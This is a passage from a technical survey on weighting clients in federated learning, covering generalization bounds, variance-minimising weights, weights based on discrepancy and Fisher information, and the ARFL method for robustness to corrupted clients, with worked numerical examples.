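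*A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* extends the model to more levels, such as phones within regions within countries. The levels nearest the top influence the bound most, because one draw there affects a large block of the data. The theorem assumes that every node on a level has the same number of branches.

None of these bounds can decide between pooled and equal weights, because with clients of equal size the two are the same. The McDiarmid argument from the previous section shows what happens for other sizes, if one treats whole clients as the independent variables. Replacing client i's distribution with another changes L_α(h) by at most α_i B, so the confidence term for unseen clients is

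B√(Σ_i α_i² ln(1/δ)/2),

provided the weights do not depend on the distributions. Unlike V, the sum Σ_i α_i² is smallest under equal weights. In the three-client federation, pooled weights amount to 1.9 equally weighted clients instead of 3.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Advocating for the Silent*, allow general weights, but for a different target. They expect unseen clients to have many examples that are rare among the participants, so they count the loss on rare examples more heavily. Their bound contains the term −B Σ_i α_i H(Z_i), where the entropy H(Z_i) measures how varied client i's data are. This term favours clients with varied data, and Wu, Xu and colleagues report better accuracy on three datasets. However, the term is linear in the weights, so on its own it would give all the weight to the client with the most varied data.

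### The weights with the least variance

For one fixed model h, the compromise between pooled and equal weights has an exact solution. Let τ² be the variance of the risk L_i(h) between clients, and σ² the average variance of the loss within a client. Client i's empirical risk then varies around the population risk with variance

s_i = τ² + σ²/m_i.

If the clients are independent and their sizes are unrelated to their risks, the weighted average has variance

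Var L̂_α(h) = Σ_i α_i² s_i = τ² Σ_i α_i² + σ²V.

The weights sum to one, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (Σ_i α_i)² ≤ (Σ_i α_i² s_i)(Σ_i 1/s_i).

The variance is therefore at least 1/Σ_i(1/s_i), and it reaches this minimum when

α_i is proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/m_i).

If τ² = 0, these are the pooled weights. If τ² is much larger than every σ²/m_i, the weights are nearly equal. Cummings and colleagues use this formula for averages over phone users and note that it is standard in meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies.

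For the three clients with σ² = 0.25, roughly the value for a model that is wrong half the time, the best weights change as follows.

| Standard deviation between clients, τ | Best weights for A, B, C | Standard deviation of the estimate: pooled | Equal | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 0.032 | 0.47, 0.36, 0.17 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
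| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.073 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

Equal weights become better than pooled weights once τ exceeds about 0.033, meaning that error rates differ between clients by a few percentage points. If every client had ten times as much data, a difference of about one percentage point would be enough. In every row, either pooled or equal weights come within about 10% of the smallest possible standard deviation, so a rough estimate of how much the clients differ is enough to choose between the two.

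This is because extra examples from one client soon stop adding information about the others. With τ = 0.1, client A's 1,000 examples give as much information about the average client as 24 examples would if all clients were alike. Client C's 100 examples are equivalent to 20. Cummings and colleagues show that taking at most 1/τ² examples from each client and weighting every example equally gives approximately the smallest possible variance. Here the limit is 100 examples per client, so the three clients get equal weights.

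Privacy is another reason to limit the largest weights. The server adds noise to hide all of a user's data, and it needs more noise if a single user can change the result greatly. Cummings and colleagues therefore cap the weights of users with a lot of data.

### Estimating the spread, and what the formula assumes

The formula needs a value for τ². Guerre and Wang (2026), in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights*, subtract the expected sampling noise from the observed spread:

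τ̂² = (1/N) Σ_i (L̂_i − L̄)² − (1/N) Σ_i σ̂_i²/m_i,

where L̄ is the plain average of the clients' empirical risks and σ̂_i² is the estimated variance of the loss on client i. If the model errs on 10%, 14% and 30% of the examples of clients A, B and C, the first term is 0.0075, the second is 0.0008 and τ̂² is 0.0066. Three clients are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Guerre and Wang's theory concerns a growing number of groups. They show that weights based on such estimates are asymptotically optimal whether or not the groups differ. The error of the average falls with the square root of the total sample if the groups are alike, but only with the square root of the number of groups if they differ.

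Guerre and Wang replace σ² with a separate estimate for each group, which can introduce bias. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) gives the same warning about weighting by inverse variance. Suppose a model errs on 10% of the examples in half the clients and on 50% in the other half, and each client has 100 examples. The true average is 30%. Weights of 1/σ_i² favour clients with low error rates, because an error rate near zero has a small sampling variance, and the estimate comes out at about 21%. Adding the true τ² of 0.04 to each variance raises the estimate to 29.6%.

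When groups differ by a fixed amount, Guerre and Wang require the number of groups to grow more slowly than the two-thirds power of the total sample size for this bias to be negligible. Equivalently, the number of clients must be well below the square of the number of examples per client. For phones with 20 examples each, that is far fewer than 400 phones. The condition is asymptotic, so 400 is only a rough guide, but large federations of phones could easily exceed it. Using one common σ² for all clients avoids this bias.

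The assumption that a client's risk does not depend on its size is harder to avoid. Cummings and colleagues call it crucial, but say it is unlikely to hold when people with different writing styles also write different amounts. Suppose half of all clients have 1,000 examples and an error rate of 10%, while the other half have 100 examples and an error rate of 30%. The typical client's error rate is 20%. Pooled weights estimate it at 12% and the variance-minimising weights at about 19%. Only equal weights give an unbiased estimate, and they do so for any relation between size and risk. This is the best argument for equal weights, although it still requires the participants to be a random sample of clients.

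The formula also concerns the risk of one fixed model, while training compares many. The best weights for that comparison depend on how much the difference in risk between two models varies from client to client. Suppose client C's labels are so noisy that every model's error rate is 20 percentage points higher there. Then τ² is large for each model, but the difference between any two models is the same on every client. Pooled weights would be close to ideal for choosing a model, even though the formula gives nearly equal weights. A large spread in error rates is therefore weak evidence for equal weights in training, unless clients also differ in which model does better.

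### Data that arrive during training

Even when the target is the pooled mixture, pooled weights can be the wrong choice if clients cannot keep their data. Marfoq and colleagues study clients that receive new examples during training and have limited memory. They bound the excess risk by an optimisation error, which measures how far the algorithm ends from the minimum of the weighted empirical risk, plus twice a generalisation error. The generalisation error is at most

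disc(D_α, D_T) + a term of order √(d/n_eff), up to logarithms.

Here α_i is the total weight that client i's examples receive during training. If the target is the pooled mixture, giving every example the same total weight minimises both parts.

The optimisation error can favour other weights. Marfoq and colleagues consider "historical" clients, which keep a fixed dataset and reuse it in every round, and "fresh" clients, which see each example in one round only. The fresh clients' data change from round to round, so the direction of the update fluctuates around the gradient of the overall objective. In the bound, part of the resulting error remains however many rounds there are, and for some data streams this is unavoidable. Putting all the weight on historical clients removes the fluctuation but ignores everything the fresh clients collect. For a pooled target, the combined bound has the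 form

c₀ + c₁√(Σ_fresh α_i²) + c₂√(Σ_i α_i²/p_i),

where p_i = m_i/m and the last sum is the skewness. Pooled weights are best when c₂ is much larger than c₁, and weights on historical clients alone are best when it is much smaller. Marfoq and colleagues estimate the ratio at the start of training and choose the weights that minimise the bound.

They tested this with historical clients holding 20% of the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their rule gave these clients 45% of the weight and reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for pooled weights and 59.8% for historical clients alone. On handwritten characters, the rule put all the weight on historical clients and reached 66.1%, compared with 55.4% for pooled weights. The theory assumes a convex loss, which these neural networks do not have, but the rule came close to the best weights found by a coarse search on both datasets.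 Fresh clients can also represent phones that are available for only one round, so the same conflict can arise when no client's data change.

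## Weights by closeness to a target distribution

Pooled and equal weights do not depend on how closely each client's data resemble the target data. If the target is a particular distribution, such as one hospital's patients, the learner can estimate each client's distance from it and give closer clients more weight. In the three-client federation, let the target be the distribution of client C, which has 100 examples. Suppose the discrepancy between C and client A, which has 1,000 examples, is 0.10, and between C and client B, which has 400, it is 0.05. Client C has too little data to train a good model alone, so the learner must choose how much weight to give A and B.

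### From selecting sources to weighting them

In *Learning from Multiple Sources*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) asked which samples a learner should use for each of several sources, given estimates of how much the sources differ. They rely on approximate triangle inequalities for expected loss. If a model predicts client B's labels well, and B's labels are close to C's on the same inputs, the model must predict C's labels fairly well too. For squared loss, the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² limits the loss on C to twice the sum of the loss on B and the expected squared difference between B's and C's labels.

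Selecting samples is a restricted form of weighting in which each example counts fully or not at all. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues allowed intermediate weights. They bounded the error of models that minimise a weighted sum of the average loss on a large but inaccurate source sample and the average loss on a small but accurate target sample. For the same problem, *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound that is always at least as tight as the bounds for using the target data alone or weighting source and target equally, because the learner can choose either of those weightings.

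In a bound of this kind, the best weight depends on two sample sizes and one distance. Let the target have m_T examples and weight α, and let the source have m_S examples, weight 1 − α and discrepancy disc from the target. The learner then minimises

(1 − α) disc + λ√(α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S),

where λ sets how much sampling error counts relative to mismatch. Write ρ = λ/disc. If m_T is at least ρ², the target should train alone. Otherwise, setting the derivative to zero gives

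α = m_T/(m_T + m_S) · [1 + m_S/√(ρ²(m_T + m_S) − m_T m_S)].

The fraction in front is the target's pooled weight, and the bracketed term grows with the distance between the source and the target. If client B is the only source for client C and λ = 1, then ρ² = 400 and α = 0.4, twice C's pooled weight of 0.2. If C had 400 examples of its own, it would gain nothing from B's data, however much B had.

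### Konstantinov and Lampert's bound and objective

Konstantinov and Lampert treat any number of sources, each compared with a trusted reference sample from the target. For weights fixed in advance, the model ĥ with the lowest weighted empirical risk satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_T(ĥ) ≤ L_T(h_T) + 4Σ_i α_i R_i + 2Σ_i α_i disc(D_i, D_T) + 6B√(ln(4/δ)/2) √V.

The first term is the target risk of the best model in the class, which no choice of weights can reduce. The second accounts for overfitting, with R_i now standing for client i's Rademacher complexity on its actual sample. The third accounts for mismatch with the target distribution, and the last is the confidence term.

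The bound follows from the earlier inequality L_T(ĥ) ≤ L_T(h_T) + 2S + 2M. The mismatch M is at most Σ_i α_i disc(D_i, D_T), and with probability at least 1 − δ the sampling error S is at most 2Σ_i α_i R_i + 3B√(ln(4/δ)/2)√V. The 3 comes from using McDiarmid's inequality to bound the largest sampling error, which adds 1, and to replace the expected complexity with its value on the sample, which adds 2 because the complexity has a factor of 2. Konstantinov and Lampert mention a similar bound in a 2013 preprint by Zhang, Zhang and Ye, which also assumes that each source's labels are a fixed function of its inputs.

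To choose the weights, Konstantinov and Lampert treat the complexity term as constant and minimise

Σ_i α_i disc_i + λ√V,

where disc_i is the discrepancy between client i's sample and the reference sample. They then train on the weighted sum. As λ grows, the weights approach the pooled weights. As λ falls to zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the reference sample itself if it counts as one of the sources. The two limits therefore amount to trusting everyone and trusting no one.

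With λ = 1, the objective is 0.100 when client C gets all the weight, and all of it is sampling error. Pooled weights reduce the sampling error to 0.026 but raise the weighted discrepancy to 0.080, for an objective of 0.106. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for clients A, B and C give a lower objective than either, 0.087, with a weighted discrepancy of 0.050 and a sampling error of 0.037.

The exact minimum is not hard to find, because the objective is convex. At the minimum there is a number ν such that every client with positive weight satisfies

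disc_i + λα_i/(m_i√V) = ν,

while a client whose discrepancy is ν or more gets no weight. Multiplying by α_i and summing over clients shows that ν is the minimum value of the objective. Solving for the weights gives

α_i proportional to m_i · max(ν − disc_i, 0), with ν set so that Σ_i m_i · max(ν − disc_i, 0)² = λ².

For λ = 1 this yields ν = 0.080 and weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Client A holds two thirds of the data but gets zero weight, because its discrepancy of 0.10 is larger than the total that the other two can reach without it. Pooling only clients B and C gives a total of 0.085, which achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over training alone. In this example, choosing which clients to include matters more than fine-tuning their weights.

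| Penalty strength λ | Best weights for A, B, C | Weighted discrepancy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.030 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.48, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.067 | 1,267 |
| 28.4 | 0.65, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.079 | 1,497 |

The value 28.4 in the last row is the sum of the VC and confidence coefficients calculated earlier for a class with d = 100. At that value of λ, the weights are almost pooled. If client C used this value from the theory, it would disregard differences of five or ten percentage points. When λ is chosen by cross-validation, the bound determines only the form of the objective, and the target data determine the scale.

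### Measuring discrepancy by flipping labels

The discrepancy is a maximum over all models in the class. Konstantinov and Lampert turn computing it into an ordinary training problem when the labels are −1 and +1 and the loss is the error rate. They assume that for every classifier h in the class, the class also contains −h, which always gives the opposite answer.

1. Replacing h with −h turns an error rate e into 1 − e on both datasets. The difference between the two error rates changes sign, so the absolute value in the definition is unnecessary.
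2. The error rate of h on client i's data is one minus its error rate on the same data with every label reversed.
3. Hence disc_i = 1 − min_h [error of h on client i's data with reversed labels + error of h on the reference data].

The minimisation is a search for one classifier that fits both the reference data and the client's data with its labels reversed. If the client's original data resembles the reference data, a classifier that is right on the reference data tends to be wrong on the reversed data, so the two error rates add up to about one and the discrepancy is close to zero. If the client has the same inputs as the target but a fifth of its labels are wrong, a classifier that is perfect on the reference data errs on 80% of the reversed labels, and the discrepancy is 0.2.

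Finding the best classifier exactly is usually intractable, so Konstantinov and Lampert minimise squared loss instead. The resulting classifier may not reach the true minimum, which makes the estimated discrepancy too low. But fitting noise in small samples makes the estimate too high.

The discrepancies can be calculated without moving the clients' data. If the server may share the reference sample, each client computes its own discrepancy and returns a single number. A dishonest client could report a false number, and Konstantinov and Lampert suggest secure hardware to guard against this. If the reference sample has to stay private, the server can run the search for the classifier by requesting gradients from the client, because the difference in risks splits into one term for the client's data and one for the reference data.

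### Tests on product reviews and damaged images

The first test used Amazon reviews of 957 products, with a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each product in turn was the target. The learner had 100 reference reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product, and Konstantinov and Lampert measured the error on 500 further reviews of the target. The weighted method had an average error of 0.289, compared with 0.301 for the reference reviews alone and 0.312 for all reviews pooled. The standard errors are about 0.002, so the differences are real but small. The next-best method, which rescaled each product's data separately before pooling, had an error of 0.298. Methods that train one model per product and take a median did worse than using the reference reviews alone.

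The second test used Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is black. Konstantinov and Lampert divided most of the photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the reference sample, and damaged from none to all of the other 59. They tried six kinds of damage, including shuffled labels, blurred images and setting every label to 1. For each number of damaged groups, they ran each of the 510 combinations of attribute and damage 100 times. They called a difference significant only if it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

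When no sources were damaged, the weighted method matched pooled training on all 85 attributes. It was significantly better than pooling in 115 of the 510 combinations with 10 damaged sources, in 370 with 30, and in 484 with all 59. Compared with training on the reference sample alone, it was significantly better in 505 combinations with 10 damaged sources and in 325 with 55. When all 59 sources were damaged, it did as well as the reference sample alone in every combination, the best result one could expect.

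The benefit depended on the type of damage. With 10 damaged sources, weighting beat pooling significantly on 61 of 85 attributes when every label was set to 1, and on none when the damage was blurring. These tests also suit the method well, because the reference sample was as large as any source and each source was either drawn from the target distribution or deliberately damaged. Clients in a federation more often differ in degree, as the Amazon products do. On the Amazon data, weighting reduced the error by only 1.2 percentage points compared with using no other data.

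### Other losses, and a target for every client

Label flipping works only for two labels and the error rate. In a more general approach, Deng, Kuzborskij and Mahdavi (2023), in *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation*, find the weights and the discrepancy together by solving

min over α, max over h, of Σ_i α_i |L̂_T(h) − L̂_i(h)| + C√V,

where L̂_T is the average loss on the target sample and C plays the role of λ. One model h has to serve all clients at once here, so the first part is never larger than the weighted sum of separate discrepancies.

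For a fixed model, the objective is convex in the weights, so gradient descent on the weights works well. For fixed weights, the model's parameters are chosen to maximise the absolute difference between two losses. This difference is generally not concave in the parameters, even for linear models with convex losses, so the problem is called convex-nonconcave. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss a model on which the clients differ more. The usual convergence proofs do not apply because they assume concavity.

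Deng and colleagues first smooth the absolute value and drop the square root over V. Without the root, the same weights remain optimal if C is suitably rescaled. In the example, C = 10 without the root gives the same weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 as λ = 1 with it. Random batches of data can inflate the average absolute difference, which is 0.1 instead of zero if two clients have equal losses but the batch differences are +0.1 and −0.1 equally often. The algorithm therefore keeps a running, corrected estimate of each client's loss difference. In every round, it updates the model to increase the objective and the weights to decrease it.

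The algorithm is guaranteed only to find an approximate stationary point, which need not minimise the bound. After a number of gradient evaluations of order 1/ε⁴, it reaches, on average, a point where another step would change the model and the weights by an amount of order ε relative to the step size. The experiment is small, with 15 sources of handwritten digits in three groups. Each group covers different digits, and each source has 80 training and 20 test images. For targets from the three groups, the learned weights gave accuracies of 80%, 70% and 55%, compared with 70%, 55% and 40% for target data alone. All the reported accuracies are within rounding of a multiple of five percentage points, which is consistent with testing on 20 images, so a gain of 10 or 15 points may represent only two or three images.

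In many federations, each client wants a model for its own data, so there is no single target and each client needs its own weights. Under Konstantinov and Lampert's objective, client i should use other clients' data only if another client's discrepancy from it is below λ/√m_i, the sampling error it would have alone. With λ = 1, this threshold is 0.032 for client A, 0.05 for client B and 0.10 for client C. Discrepancy satisfies the triangle inequality, so clients A and B must be at least 0.05 apart. Both therefore train alone, while client C gives 60% of the weight to client B's data. Large clients supply data to small ones and get little in return, so they could be hard to persuade to take part.

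Giving each target its own weights also means a separate training run for each. Deng and colleagues note that these runs all minimise weighted sums of the same N client losses. If those losses are strongly convex and smooth, the best parameters change gradually with the weights, so a neural network can learn to predict a target's model from its weights, with no training run for that target. The network learns from n problems already solved by direct training, and its error falls as n^(−2/(2+N)), so with ten sources, halving the error takes 64 times as many solved problems. Ignoring constants, prediction saves computation only if the number of targets exceeds about (1/ε)^(1+N/2), which is a million for ten sources and an error of ε = 0.1. The method could suit a few data providers serving millions of users. If the targets are the clients themselves, there are only N of them, and direct training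 takes less computation.

### Weights from Fisher information

Discrepancy measures the worst case over all models. A different approach measures how far each client would pull the estimated parameters away from the target's. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, assume that the target and sources follow the same statistical model with different parameters. Their weights depend on the Fisher information J, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data changes as a parameter changes. When J is larger, a given number of examples determines the parameter more precisely.

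Take one parameter, with value θ_T for the target and θ_S for a single source. Each target example counts 1 and each source example counts w. Zhang and colleagues measure error by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss from using the learned distribution in place of the true one. For large samples it is approximately

½ · [m_T + w²m_S + t(wm_S)²]/(m_T + wm_S)², where t = J(θ_S − θ_T)².

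The term with t is squared bias, and the rest is variance. The minimum is at

w = 1/(1 + t m_S).

The source data then count as w m_S = 1/(1/m_S + t) target examples in total. This number stays below 1/t however large m_S is. A similar limit applies to the variance-minimising weights for a typical client.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learner should use all available source examples if it weights them correctly. Suppose the target has 100 examples and t = 0.01. If source and target examples count equally, twice the divergence is smallest with 100 source examples, at 0.0075, and rises to 0.0092 with 1,000, so discarding 900 of them would help. With the best weights, twice the divergence falls from 0.0067 with 100 source examples to 0.0052 with 1,000. The extra examples still reduce the variance, and the bias stays limited because each source example's weight, relative to a target example,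 drops from 0.5 to 0.09.

A single source always gets some weight in this analysis, while client A got none under Konstantinov and Lampert's objective. This is because their objective penalises discrepancy in proportion to the weight, whereas the divergence here includes the square of the bias. The bias from a small weight on a distant source therefore adds almost nothing to the divergence.

With several sources, let a_i be source i's share of the total source weight, and let the model have d parameters. The quantity t becomes

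t = Σ_i a_i²/m_i + (θ̄ − θ_T)ᵀ J (θ̄ − θ_T)/d, where θ̄ = Σ_i a_i θ_i.

Choosing the shares to minimise t is a convex quadratic problem with a unique solution, and the sources together should then count as 1/t target examples. The second term depends only on the average of the source parameters, so two sources that err in opposite directions can cancel out. A sum of separate discrepancies does not allow for this. The theorem therefore rules out discarding samples before choosing the weights, but a source can still get a share of zero if a closer one errs in the same direction.

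The derivation assumes that the source parameters lie within a distance of order 1/√m_T of the target's, which is about the target's own sampling error. Zhang and colleagues say they assume this without loss of generality, but that claim seems too strong because the assumption excludes the distant clients for which weighting matters most. Neural networks may also violate the theorem's conditions, since different parameters can give identical predictions.

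The method still improved results. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. The target style had ten labelled pictures of each kind. Average accuracy was 16.7% with target data alone, 54.3% with all sources unweighted and 57.1% with the computed weights. Nearly all of the gain came from adding the sources. An earlier method that chooses how many samples to use, without weighting them, reached 55.8%.

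The quality of the weights depends on the quality of the target model used to compute them. The algorithm begins with target data alone, then recomputes the weights after every pass over the data as the model improves. On Office-Home, a smaller collection with four styles, recomputing the weights gave a score of 79.6%. Fixing them at their initial values gave 75.7%, lower than the 77.2% for unweighted training on all the data. When every style was a target with its own weights and model, the method scored 79.1% on Office-Home, compared with 76.4% for equal weighting. On DomainNet, it scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for equal weighting.

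### Converting mixture risk into target risk

The discrepancy-based bounds add a fixed term for mismatch to the risk on the mixture. For one source, one target and two labels, *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) replaces this term with an exact calculation of the largest excess risk a model can have on the target, given that its excess risk on the mixture is at most t. A model's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest possible risk. The paper uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), which support vector machines minimise.

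At each input x, a distribution's margin is the probability of label +1 minus the probability of label −1. Its vote is the margin times the density of inputs at x, so the vote is strong where the distribution has many examples with clear labels. The mixture's vote is the weighted average of the target's and the source's. For example, if the target's vote is 0.2 with weight 1 − u and the source's is −0.3 with weight u, the mixture's vote is 0.2 − 0.5u. The more likely label at x is then the same under the mixture as under the target as long as u is below 0.4.

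Let Q(x) be the mixture's vote divided by the target's. Where Q is positive, a mistake that adds one unit to the mixture's risk adds 1/Q units to the target's. Where Q is zero or negative, a model can be perfect for the mixture and wrong for the target. The worst possible model is wrong for the target at all of these points. It then makes mistakes where Q is positive, starting where 1/Q is largest, until they add t to the mixture's risk.

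One of Chen and Feng's examples has three inputs that are equally common in the target, all labelled +1. Half of the source data is at the first input and a sixth is at the second, both labelled −1, and the remaining third is at the last input, labelled +1. Source and target each have weight one half, so Q is −1/4, 1/4 and 1 at the three inputs. A classifier that minimises the mixture risk gets the first input wrong, so its error rate on the target is one third. Each unit of mixture risk above the minimum can add four units of target risk until the second input is entirely misclassified, and then one unit at the third input.

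A second example shows what discrepancy misses. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the target's margin is x/4. One source agrees with the target and has clearer labels, with margin 3x/4. The other weakly favours the opposite labels, with margin −x/8. If either source gets half the weight, the more likely label under the mixture still matches the target's everywhere. If training reduces the excess risk on the mixture to 0.05, the excess risk on the target is at most 0.025 with the agreeing source but can be 0.20 with the opposing one.

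For error rates, the discrepancy in this example is half the average absolute difference between the margins, provided the class contains the classifier that splits at zero. It is 0.125 for the agreeing source and 0.094 for the opposing one. If the two sources had equally many examples, Konstantinov and Lampert's objective would therefore give more weight to the opposing source, even though its labels point the wrong way. Discrepancy penalises the agreeing source, which is far from the target only because its labels are more reliable. With the agreeing source at half weight, the additive term 2M in the earlier bound also stays at 0.125 however much data there is, although a model that is perfect for this mixture is also perfect for the target.

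The conversion is hard to use because it depends on densities and label probabilities that the learner does not know, and Chen and Feng leave its estimation to future work. It also addresses only part of the problem, because the source affects how small t can get. In their simulations with 50 target and 1,000 source examples, they rotated the source's decision boundary by 135 degrees. With equal weights on source and target, the votes nearly cancelled in many places, and the predictions there varied from one training sample to the next. Pooled weights gave a larger effective sample size, which made the predictions in those places more stable, but the model had learned the source's labels and was consistently wrong there.

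Chen and Feng also prove a limit on what a source can contribute under any learning method. They consider linear boundaries where the source's direction is s times the target's plus a perpendicular part of length at most τ. The best achievable excess error rate is then of order

1/(m_T + s²/(1/m_S + τ²)).

With s = 1, the source's contribution has the same form as in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, with τ² in place of t. If τ = 0.1, even unlimited source data count for at most about 100 target examples, up to constants, because one can know the source perfectly and still not know in which direction the target differs from it. Chen and Feng construct a procedure that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit without prior knowledge of s or τ. It checks the source-assisted model against target data, but they do not show how to run it efficiently.

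If a client's labels are systematically reversed, flipping them would make its data valuable, but a non-negative weight can at best ignore the data. Chen and Feng prove that, for one class of such problems, the worst-case error of support vector machines with non-negative weights is exponentially larger than that of a method that can flip labels, if the source has at least twice as many examples as the target. The guaranteed gap can still be tiny in absolute terms. For 10 target and 100 source examples, the lower bound on the weighted method's error is about three in a billion. When Konstantinov and Lampert's label-flipping calculation gives a discrepancy close to 1, a single classifier fits both the reference data and the client's data with its labels flipped. Their method then gives that client little or no weight, although the same calculation shows that flipping the labels would make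 its data useful.

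## Weights learned from the clients' training losses

Weighting clients by closeness to a target requires trusted data from that target. Li and colleagues doubt that a federation can count on having such data, because the server cannot inspect the clients' data to check which clients to trust. Their method, Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning (ARFL), instead uses the clients' training losses and treats a much higher loss as a sign of corrupted data, such as photographs with wrong labels.

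### The bound and the closed-form weights

The starting point is a bound for weights fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L_α(h) ≤ Σ_i α_i L̂_i(h) + 2Σ_i α_i R_i + 3B√(ln(4/δ)/2) √V,

with R_i and V as in the previous section. Konstantinov and Lampert go on from a bound of this kind to the risk on a fixed target, which adds a discrepancy term. Li and colleagues stop at the risk on the mixture D_α. They treat the complexity term as constant, drop the square root over V, and minimise

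Σ_i α_i L̂_i(w) + (λ/2) Σ_i α_i²/m_i

over the model's parameters w and the weights α together.

For a given model, this is a convex quadratic problem in the weights. At the minimum there is a number η such that every client with positive weight satisfies

L̂_i + λα_i/m_i = η,

while every client with zero weight has a loss of at least η. If the left side differed between two clients with positive weight, moving a little weight to the client with the smaller value would lower the objective. Solving for the weights gives α_i = m_i · max(η − L̂_i, 0)/λ. Let P be the set of clients with positive weight, M_P their total number of examples and L̄_P their average loss per example. The weights sum to one, so

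η = L̄_P + λ/M_P,

α_i = (m_i/M_P) · [1 + M_P(L̄_P − L̂_i)/λ] for each client in P.

A client in P gets a weight larger than its share of P's examples if its loss is below the average over those examples, and a smaller weight if its loss is above that average. A client with a loss of η or more gets zero weight. To find P, the server sorts the clients from lowest to highest loss and adds them one at a time, as long as the newest client's weight is positive.

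Suppose the current model has losses of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90 on clients A, B and C, which have 1,000, 400 and 100 examples. With λ = 1,500, all three clients get positive weight. Their average loss, weighted by number of examples, is 0.353 and the cut-off η is 1.353, so client A's weight is 1,000 × (1.353 − 0.30)/1,500 = 0.70. With λ = 500, including all three would put the cut-off at 0.687, below client C's loss, so C gets zero weight. The cut-off for A and B alone is 0.314 + 500/1,400 = 0.671.

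| λ | Weights for A, B, C | Cut-off η | Weighted training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0.300 |
| 500 | 0.74, 0.26, 0 | 0.67 | 0.313 |
| 1,500 | 0.70, 0.27, 0.03 | 1.35 | 0.332 |
| 15,000,000 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | about 10,000 | 0.353 |

### The alternating algorithm

ARFL alternates between improving the model and recomputing the weights. At the start, every client reports the initial model's loss on its training data. Each round then works like a round of FedAvg, except that the chosen clients also measure this loss for the current model before they train, and return it with their new parameters. The server averages the parameters using the current weights, rescaled to sum to one over the chosen clients. It then recomputes all the weights from the formula, using the last reported loss for each client that wasn't chosen.

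Reusing old losses saves communication, but the losses can be many rounds out of date. In one experiment, the server picked 32 of 1,039 clients per round, so a client reported about once every 32 rounds. Li and colleagues cite a guarantee that alternating minimisation converges to a critical point. That guarantee assumes an exact minimum at each step, whereas ARFL takes some gradient steps on a few clients.

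### Experiments with corrupted clients

Li and colleagues tested ARFL on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Shakespeare. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. FEMNIST has 62 kinds of handwritten character, with one client per writer. The Shakespeare task is to predict the next character in a play's text, with one client for each of 71 speaking roles. The researchers corrupted 30% or 50% of the clients by shuffling a client's labels, giving all its examples the same randomly chosen label, or adding noise to its inputs. Each result is the average accuracy on clean test data over five runs.

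| Dataset | Clean: FedAvg / ARFL | Half shuffled | Half with one label | Half with noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.6 / 73.4 | 47.0 / 69.7 | 51.8 / 70.3 | 73.6 / 73.3 |
| FEMNIST | 82.1 / 82.3 | 39.7 / 81.4 | 48.5 / 81.3 | 78.3 / 79.4 |
| Shakespeare | 53.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 51.6 | 41.9 / 51.7 | 50.4 / 51.0 |

With wrong labels, ARFL was also much more accurate than three methods designed to resist bad clients. The best of these on CIFAR-10, when half the clients had shuffled labels, was Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that lie close to many others. It reached 52.3% accuracy. Noisy inputs did little harm even to FedAvg, so they were a weak test. On FEMNIST, ARFL's accuracy was still above 79% when 70% of the clients were corrupted.

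CIFAR-10 was the easiest case for a method based on losses. Every client had about the same number of photographs and the same mix of classes, so a large difference in loss was almost certainly due to corruption. FEMNIST and Shakespeare are better evidence because writers and roles differ even without corruption. But shuffling all of a client's labels is drastic compared with differences in handwriting. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 30% of the CIFAR-10 clients, accuracy fluctuated more from round to round if the clients were more unequal in size and class mix.

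The choice of λ is a bigger problem. The default was λ = m, the total number of examples, for corrupted data and λ = 10,000m for clean data. With the larger value, a loss 5 above the average reduces a client's pooled weight by only 0.05%, so ARFL is nearly the same as FedAvg. The results on clean data therefore don't measure how much protection against corruption hurts performance when no client is corrupted. To choose between the two defaults, an operator would have to know in advance whether the data were corrupted.

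In a separate test with ten unequal CIFAR-10 clients, three of them shuffled, Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.1m to 100m. Very small values put all the weight on a single client. The shuffled clients got no weight for λ up to 2.5m, and accuracy was highest at λ = m. At that setting, the shuffled clients' weights had all fallen to zero after 350 rounds, and the seven clean clients' weights were close to their sample shares. But Li and colleagues measured accuracy on a clean test set, and a federation without trusted data would not have one to choose λ with.

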